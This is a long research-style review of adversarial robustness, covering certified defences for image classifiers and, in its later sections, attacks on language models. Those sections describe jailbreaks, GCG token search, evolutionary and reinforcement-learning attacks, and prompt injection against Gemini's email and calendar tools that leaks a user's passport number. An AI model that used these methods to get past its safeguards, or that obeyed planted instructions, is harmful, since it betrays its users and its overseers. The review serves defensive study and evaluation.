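Robust learning also needs more data. In one example task, each input has 10,000 values. One class follows a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, the other follows the reverse, and every value has added noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use a single training example as its weights. The pattern then contributes about 10,000 to the score of a new input and the noise only about 2,500, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights also contain that example's noise. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can exploit this noise to lower the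 score by about 20,000, so the attack nearly always works. Averaging 20 examples removes most of the noise from the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 6,000, and the classifier almost always stays right. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that no learning method avoids the extra need for data in tasks of this type, and that this need can grow roughly with the square root of the number of values.

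A model may also need many more weights to be robust than to fit its training data. It can be easy to mislead if its slope, the most that its score can change per unit of distance between inputs, is steep. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, a model with p weights that fits n noisy training examples of d values each must have a slope of at least about √(nd/p). Roughly n weights are enough to fit the data, but keeping the slope near 1 takes about n × d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million weights instead of 50,000.

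The largest networks in the scaling study had more weights than that and were still far from robust. The theorem allows this, because it gives a necessary number of weights, not a sufficient one. It also applies only to models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise in those labels justifies, and a network trained once on each of 100 million synthetic images may not fit them that closely. Computation currently seems to limit robustness more than the number of weights does, since the network with 79 million weights did better than the one with 267 million when both used the same amount of computation.

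### Changes that training did not cover

Adversarial training only addresses the changes that the defender included in it. The ImageNet model by Wang and colleagues trained only against l∞ changes of up to 4/255. Under l2 changes of length up to 2, it kept 70.4% accuracy, close to its 71.0% under the l∞ attack. This isn't very surprising, because changing every value of a 224-pixel image by 4/255 already gives an l2 length of about 6. Accuracy fell to 46.7% when the limit was an l1 distance of 75, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Under that limit, an attacker can change a few values by much more than the 4/255 allowed in training. The design of the network also matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports that replacing the first layer of several networks with a small stack of convolutions improved robustness to l∞ attacks, and improved it even more against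 l1 and l2 attacks absent from training.

Allowing larger changes has a similar effect, even if the defender trains for them. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step training gave a small CIFAR-10 network a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, compared with 10% for guessing.

Robust networks still make confident mistakes on images far from ordinary ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted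 a narrower range of images, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue that a network cannot become robust until this range shrinks to roughly the human range. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, together with a simplified geometric model.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, but the similarity of the four scores is informative. A fairer test used 17 robust models that had not been used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed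 with one another 81% of the time.

Training against every kind of change at once may require a much larger model. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task that shows why. In a simplified version, each input consists of three encrypted copies of its class, each with its own very long key. The attacker may replace one copy, and the choice of distance determines which one. A small model has room for only one key, so it can read only one copy. If the trainer knows the distance in advance, the model can store the key to a copy that the attacker cannot touch. But if the attacker chooses the distance after training, they can pick one that exposes the readable copy and replace that copy with one from an input of the other class. A model with all three keys can take a majority vote and resist every choice, but it has to be about three times as large.

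In the example with 10,000 encrypted values, a model of size 10¹⁰ is large enough to be robust if the trainer knows the attack distance in advance. If the attacker chooses the distance after training, no efficient model smaller than 2.5 × 10¹² is robust. The theorem assumes that a model cannot compress the keys and that each key is useless for every other position. Photographs seem to be a less extreme case, since training against l∞ changes alone gave the ImageNet model considerable resistance to l1 and l2 changes.

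## Can a defender prove that no misleading input exists?

A better attack might lower the robust accuracy of even the best adversarially trained networks. A certificate removes this doubt for a particular image, because it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Limiting the slope

The simplest certificate uses a limit on how fast the score can change. If a two-class score is m at the original input and changes by at most L per unit of distance, no change to the input shorter than m/L can flip the answer. A score of 3 with L = 10 gives a certified radius of 0.3. With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for the gap between the top score and each of the others, and keeps the smallest radius.

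Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually far too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues' layer caps multiply to about 790,000, so a score of 10 would certify only changes shorter than about 0.00001.

The product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles one value and halves another, and the next layer halves the first value and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

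A defender can avoid this by building the network from parts that never move two inputs further apart. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect inputs without changing the distances between them. Their activation function, which replaces some values with their absolute values, also never increases distances. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture, possibly reversing the sign of its values. Their network therefore shifts features to neighbouring positions instead of using convolutions.

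An ordinary training step would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation. This took little enough computation that they could train networks with up to two billion weights, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Certifying an image takes little more computation than running the network once, because L is already known. However, a network with a small L everywhere has less freedom to fit its data. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) concludes that such networks lack the capacity to learn large gaps between scores.

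### Following one image through the network

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs. Interval bound propagation needs to cover only the perturbation set around one image, and computes the range that each value inside the network can take. Consider a network with two pixels and two neurons:

score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 0.75

It answers "cat" if the score is positive. Both pixels of the original image are 0.5, so the score is 0.25. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, which allows values from 0.4 to 0.6. The calculation then goes as follows:

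1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. After the ReLU step, the first neuron's output lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second neuron's between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15.

The bound is negative, so the method gives no certificate, but the score can't fall that low. The first neuron reaches 0.8 only if both pixels are 0.4, and the second reaches 0.2 only if the first pixel is 0.6, so both can't happen at once. Interval bounds don't account for such connections between neurons, and the error can grow with each layer.

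The method's advantage is speed. For a layer with weights W and constants b, inputs within r of the midpoints μ give outputs within |W|r of the midpoints Wμ + b, where |W| is W with any minus signs removed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

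A linear relaxation gives a tighter bound by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The first neuron's input is always positive here, so its ReLU changes nothing. The second neuron's input, a, can be positive or negative. Over its range from −0.2 to 0.2, max(0, a) is never above the line 0.5a + 0.1. Substituting this line gives

score ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85

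The right-hand side is lowest when both pixels are 0.4, where it equals −0.05. This bound is closer to the true minimum because the formula includes which pixels each neuron depends on, but it still doesn't certify the image. In a large network, following these formulas back through every layer takes much more time and memory than computing intervals.

### Checking every case

An exact verifier can settle the question by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ is at most x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. The score is positive in both cases, so no misleading input exists.

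Branch and bound does the same for larger networks. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem in two, and computes a bound for each half. It drops any half that the bound proves safe, and stops if it finds a real misleading input. Otherwise it splits what remains on another neuron. If 50 neurons could take either sign, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵, which fits with the search problem being NP-hard.

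Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If time ran out, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable. At that limit, checking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could take up to 69 days on one machine. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 neurons, and that even these networks needed special training that limited what they could learn.

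An exhaustive search can also find misleading inputs that gradient-guided search misses. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD and ten restarts, and every attempt failed. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit of 0.1 then found a version of the image that the network classified as a 2.

### Training networks to be provable

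Interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network, but a defender can train a network to make them tight. Gowal and colleagues computed the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. They started with a perturbation limit of zero and raised it slowly, because training was unstable otherwise. This raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 6.1% at 1/255.

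According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the best recent methods for this kind of training are still based on interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports further gains from having a network learn from an adversarially trained one, though this takes noticeably more computation during training or verification.

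### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies every copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

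σΦ⁻¹(p)

in l2 distance can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. As before, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the image. Moving it by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement, and even its share of votes for the top class falls only to

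Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The top class's guaranteed share of the votes stays above one half as long as the attacker moves the image by a distance r below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, the top class gets at least 91% of the votes, and after a move of 1.0 it gets at least 63%. No method can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because the base classifier might have the flat boundary that produces this worst case.

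The defender can't calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. Researchers commonly classify 10,000 noisy copies and compute a lower bound on p that is correct with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ.

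The extra runs take a lot of computing time. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed 14 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, or about 39 hours for the whole test set.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Many defenders therefore run a denoiser, usually taken from an image-generating model, before the classifier. Sun and colleagues tested one such system at several noise levels (σ). At σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 57.0% at a radius of 0.5, but none at a radius of 1.0. At σ = 1.0, it classified 48.0% correctly and certified 32.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.3% at a radius of 1.0.

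Their own method chooses a noise level for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so a second smoothed classifier makes it, and the certificate holds only within the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 3.1% at a radius of 2.5. The best single noise level certified 2.2% at the larger radius.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that denoisers misjudge the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They used gradient-guided search to find noise that makes these errors especially harmful, then trained the classifier on the resulting images.

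### Many small changes

An l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees little against an attacker who changes every pixel. If all d values of an image change by δ, the l2 length of the change is δ√d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is about 55, so the radius covers changes of only about 5/255 per value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers changes of less than 1/255 per value.

A different kind of noise wouldn't help much. Suppose the base classifier looks only at the total of all 3,072 pixel values. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each value mostly cancels out, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28. The attacker's changes all have the same sign, so they add up. Adding 5.35/255 to each value raises the total by about 64, or 2.33 standard deviations, which is enough to reduce a 99% majority to 50%. Other noise distributions would give similar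 results, because the total of many independent values is close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of each.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) turned this argument into a theorem about noise that is independent and has the same symmetric distribution for each pixel value. In the two-class version of the example, its formula limits what such noise can certify to about 16/255 per value, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allowed any noise distribution. Guaranteeing a fixed l∞ radius still requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values, until the noise drowns out the image.

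The theorems cover only guarantees that would hold for every possible base classifier, so they don't limit methods that examine the network. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, which gives defenders a second way around the barrier. If an image has 224 pixels per side instead of 56, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The defender can then use four times as much noise and get an l2 radius four times as large, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d. This works only if the classifier doesn't need the finer detail.

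Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. This raises the largest radius they can certify, but when the two smaller images are the same size, that maximum still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

### Certified accuracy so far

The table shows recent results for l2 changes. Hu and colleagues' figures come from Lipschitz certificates, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' from smoothing.

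| Images | l2 radius | Source | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
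| ImageNet | 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68% | 29% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images at a radius of 1.0, but it requires thousands of runs per image and has a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at that radius in 2019. The newer ImageNet figures are rough because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, giving a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

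These radii are small. A radius of 0.14 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 levels out of 255, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level each. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for l∞ changes on CIFAR-10. SABR, STAPS and TAPS are newer training methods that build on interval bounds.

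| Training method | l∞ limit | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

For networks trained for provability, fewer than one image in 200 withstands the attack at 8/255 but cannot be certified. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, about 40 points above the certified accuracy of the provable networks. Loose proofs explain almost none of that difference. The provable networks are weaker because their training makes them misclassify about half of the unaltered images. But the 75.3% is only an upper bound on accuracy against every possible attack within the limit, and such a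 network is too large for exact verification and too irregular for the fast methods.

The 35.3% isn't the record either. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* says that Lipschitz-based methods lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept 70.4% accuracy under attacks with an l2 length of up to 2. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40% accuracy at that radius. The l∞ changes that Wang's model was trained to resist can be twice as long as the largest radius in Hedayatnia's tests.

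### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They worry that users will take a "guarantee" as protection against attacks in general and neglect other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater".

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels would hardly matter to people, but it is an l2 change of about 2.2, more than twice the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the first table. Cullen and colleagues point out that ordinary certificates are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. An attacker can also choose changes that are small under a different distance measure from the one the certificate uses. One network had Lipschitz certificates for 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius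 of 0.14, but its accuracy was only 21.0% when attackers could change every value by up to 8/255.

Some images have no certificate. If a system certifies 64% of images, an attacker who chooses the starting image can pick one of the other 36%.

A certified answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything can be certified on every image, and a misleading image can also have a certificate. In a test, researchers know the original image and its correct label, but a deployed system has only the image it receives. If that image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the model would have given the original the same answer. The system has no way to check whether the change was that small, or whether the answer to the original was right. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing the radius helps attackers, because they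 can skip changes too small to work. They recommend showing it only to trusted users.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a verifier's computed lower bound on a score is barely above zero, the exact bound may be negative. Hu and colleagues train with 16-bit numbers and an approximation that lets their matrices drift from being orthogonal, and they correct the drift after each pass through the data. Any remaining drift could make L slightly larger than the certificate assumes. Cullen and colleagues mention differential privacy, a field with similar mathematical guarantees, where researchers found attacks that exploit rounding in software.

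The proof also doesn't cover mistakes elsewhere in the system or stop someone from stealing the model. For example, a certificate for a 224-pixel image doesn't cover the program that shrinks an uploaded photograph to that size, and a small change to the model's input may correspond to a large change in the upload.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but think that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. That is a reasonable concern about how people use certificates, but it doesn't weaken the proofs. The claim that attacks always succeed is about every accurate model, so one counterexample refutes it. Gowal and colleagues certified 91.95% of MNIST digits for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Rounding errors aside, those digits have no misleading inputs within that limit. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is a counterexample with colour photographs,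 though only for much smaller changes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks in the second table are too inaccurate to be counterexamples.

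## Does the argument hold for language models?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests. A misleading input is text that makes the model do something it should have refused or ignored. In a jailbreak, the user writes that text. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for another person.

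A user who writes a jailbreak has no reason to hide it, so they can use almost any text, and no simple distance describes the set of allowed perturbations. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that formal worst-case guarantees so far exist only for small models in toy settings. The evidence on language models therefore comes almost entirely from attacks.

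### Choosing among tokens

Suppose an attacker wants the model to produce a particular text. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that text, and the attacker looks for a prompt that minimises it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and everything after that is differentiable, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding. But an attacker who can only type must put a real token at each position, so they can't move gradually from "cat" to "dog".

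The gradient can still estimate the effect of a swap. If g is the gradient at one position, a is the embedding of the current token and b is the embedding of its replacement, then

change in loss ≈ g · (b − a)

Attackers use the same approximation on images, where they can take a smaller step when the approximation is poor. They can't do this with text, because swapping one token for another always covers the whole distance between them.

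Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and the loss is 5 − 4e + 4e². The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 5, and the only other token is at e = 1.2. The slope at 0 is −4, so a linear estimate from the gradient gives a loss of 0.2 after the swap, but the loss rises to 5.96. An attacker who could choose any value of e would pick 0.5, where the loss is 4, but no token is there, and rounding to the nearest one leads back to 0.

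Early attacks on language models had poor results. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing text attacks on three models. The attacks changed up to 30 tokens of a harmless conversation to make the model output a chosen toxic phrase. When the attacker's tokens came after the question, the better attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% of the time on LLaMA, a newer model. Neither had safety training. The same attack succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some safety training.

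Carlini and colleagues showed that text attacks were too weak to establish that Vicuna was robust, even though it looked robust against them. They set up cases where brute force had confirmed that a misleading prompt existed, and the best text attacks still failed to find one.

Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a better search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. With 20 tokens to choose and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 single swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient only to estimate each swap's effect and shortlist the promising ones. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist and keeps the swap with the lowest measured loss.

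GCG made Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. An earlier method that also used a shortlist and ran the model equally often succeeded in 25. It chose one position in advance at each step, while GCG considered swaps at every position. Two methods that search over continuous quantities and then convert them to tokens never produced the exact text. So the gradient was useful, but only with extensive direct testing to correct its errors.

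### Inputs that aren't words

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can feed it arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. The search is then continuous again, and PGD works much as it does on images. An attacker can't do this to a chatbot that accepts only text, but defenders can use embedding attacks in training because they take much less computation than token searches. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xhonneux and colleagues in which resistance to embedding attacks could carry over to attacks made of real tokens.

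Images give outside attackers a similar freedom. In many models that accept both text and images, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and another component converts these into the same form as token embeddings, but they don't have to match the embedding of any word. The attacker can also make small changes to many thousands of pixel values, whereas a typical text attack changes only a few dozen tokens. While their text attacks were failing, Carlini and colleagues easily made open-source models of this kind produce harmful text by changing only the image.

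Tests by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 showed that commercial models are still vulnerable to misleading images. The researchers deliberately used only existing methods, so their success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

These attacks change how a model interprets an image without changing the rules it follows. A model might identify a photograph of one person as another and then answer as usual, but about the wrong person. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the request appears harmless. Images designed to make a model break its rules transfer much less reliably than these attacks do to systems the attacker can't inspect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to low-level visual features, which different models share.

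An attacker who completely controls what a model sees still can't completely control its answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking a model with access to current news who died today. No picture will make an honest model name someone who is alive, because the news contradicts that answer.

### Attacks by people and by other models

In image classification, simple gradient programs found misleading inputs far better than people could. On text the order has reversed, at least for now. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used four kinds of attack:

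- Gradient-guided token search, using GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, where a language model proposes texts, sees how the defended system responds, and has its weights updated to favour what worked.
- Evolutionary search, where a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and a second model scores the results.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

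The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks. The tests used different tasks and models, so the rows don't rank the defences.

| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds instructions to the prompt | 3 | 95% to 99% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | 4 | 71% to 94% |
| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | 2 | 95% for one, every trial for the other |

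Almost none of this relied on the gradient. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG on only one of the twelve defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work directly with text. GCG also takes a lot of computation. With its standard settings, it runs the model 512 times in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times for 20 tokens. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The figures for the two methods come from different tasks, but the gap is very large.

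One likely reason is that a language model can rewrite a whole sentence while keeping its meaning, whereas GCG changes one token at a time without regard to meaning. The evolutionary search also doesn't need access to the weights.

Access to a defence's design still helped the attacker. One defence runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and compares the two runs. The search beat it 76% of the time without details of its design, and 95% of the time after Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the defence's paper and code. Training models on a fixed collection of attacks failed as a defence, much as it had for image classifiers.

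People did even better than the evolutionary search. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to 500 of them worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

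Some systems resisted attacks better than others. A standard set of fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time without added defences and between 47% and 81% of the time with them. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these success rates, but they didn't test this. The detector that let through the fewest attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

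Measuring success is harder for language models than for images, where a program can compare labels. An automated attacker sometimes learns to score well without misleading the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against them.

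These results are strong evidence that a determined attacker can get past current defences for language models, but not that gradient-guided search will find the way. They also come from tests of defences that were added to models, often by academic researchers. Developers who can retrain the model itself have more options.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how Google attacked and then retrained Gemini. In the main test, the model acts as an assistant that can read and send email or read and edit a calendar. The attacker plants a text in an email or calendar entry, and succeeds if the model sends out private information from earlier in the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker never sees the conversation, so a single text has to work on many of them. The success rate is the share of 500 unseen conversations on which the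 best text worked.

Google used three main attacks, none of which uses a gradient. In the first, a language model writes the texts and sees only Gemini's output. In the second, two language models write and criticise the texts, guided by the probability that Gemini will do what the attacker wants. The third adds random tokens to a text and keeps those that raise this probability. Google had also tried the gradient-guided attack GCG, but dropped it after early tests because the random-token search found transferable attacks more efficiently.

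Google generated thousands of successful attacks on earlier versions of Gemini, paired them with safe responses, and added the pairs to Gemini 2.5's training data. The examples included attacks through email but not through the calendar.

| Task | Model | Written by a model | Written and criticised | Random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
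| Calendar | Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The random-token search, the closest of the three to GCG, nearly stopped working. The success rates of attacks in ordinary language fell much less, and on the calendar task the simplest of these attacks remained almost as successful as before. A developer who had tested only with random tokens would have thought the problem was almost solved. Tests with fixed attacks were also misleading. The success rate of 1,799 prompts designed to mislead Gemini 2.0 dropped from 92% to 18% with the new model.

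Masking can also occur without a gradient. In eight of the 24 attack-defence combinations that Google tested on Gemini 2.0, attacks designed against the undefended model worked better than attacks designed against the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a noisy or uneven score to follow, much as a masked gradient does.

On the calendar task, a simple warning helped more than the training did. When Google followed the outside text with a warning not to reveal private information, the strongest attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits this simple test unusually well, and that it would hinder users who want the assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

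They saw no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, whereas image classifiers lose accuracy. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, but this doesn't show how well it would have done without the training. They also tested only the model itself, not the public product, which has further safeguards.

Shi and colleagues say there is an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. The work they cite is about classifiers and supports a weaker claim. For example, in Gilmer's study of points on two spheres, a robust solution exists and one network learned it. Google's own measurements are better evidence, but they only show that this round of training didn't solve the problem.

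### Longer reasoning

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. This might help a model notice that an instruction came from an email and not from the user. Shi and colleagues found that more capable versions of Gemini weren't automatically harder to attack and were sometimes easier, because they followed the attacker's instructions better. They cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues as preliminary evidence that capability combined with deliberate reasoning can improve robustness.

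In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on five tasks, with and without a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens. Without any added defence, the share of successful attempts was lower with reasoning on two tasks and higher on three. The largest fall was from 28.8% to 10.7%, and the largest rise was from 2.9% to 12.8%. The comparison was not controlled, because different people made different numbers of attempts on each version. The measure is noisy enough that one of the defences appeared to make the model easier to attack.

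Attackers can also use more computation. The evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its largest reasoning budget, to rewrite attacks. Longer reasoning favours the defender only if the defender gains more from it than the attacker does, and these figures don't show which side gains more.

### A proof that guardrails must fail?

In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that attackers will always be able to get past a model's guardrails. Guardrails are the rules, filters and training that keep a model within a policy. In the announcement, the proof's author, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, says that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against every adversarial prompt. If the proof were sound, it would show that such a prompt exists for every language model, including future ones.

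Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. The argument makes these assumptions:

- A prompt is a string of any length, and the system has unlimited computation.
- The policy marks infinitely many prompts as unacceptable. (Adding harmless words to an unacceptable prompt gives a longer one.)
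- A guardrail is a checker that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it.

The theorem is that no such checker can verify every true statement related to the policy. The proof uses the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is an unacceptable prompt. There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for some of them.

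A program could go through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then print that x. If n is a million, writing down n takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program of about 10,020 bits would have printed something that requires more than a million bits. That is impossible, so the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true for some.

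This argument validly shows that some facts about strings have no proof. But the unprovable fact is how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail can block a prompt without this information. Vassilev defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the system has already blocked the prompt in the proof. The program in the proof must also recognise unacceptable prompts to go through them, so it would itself be a perfect filter.

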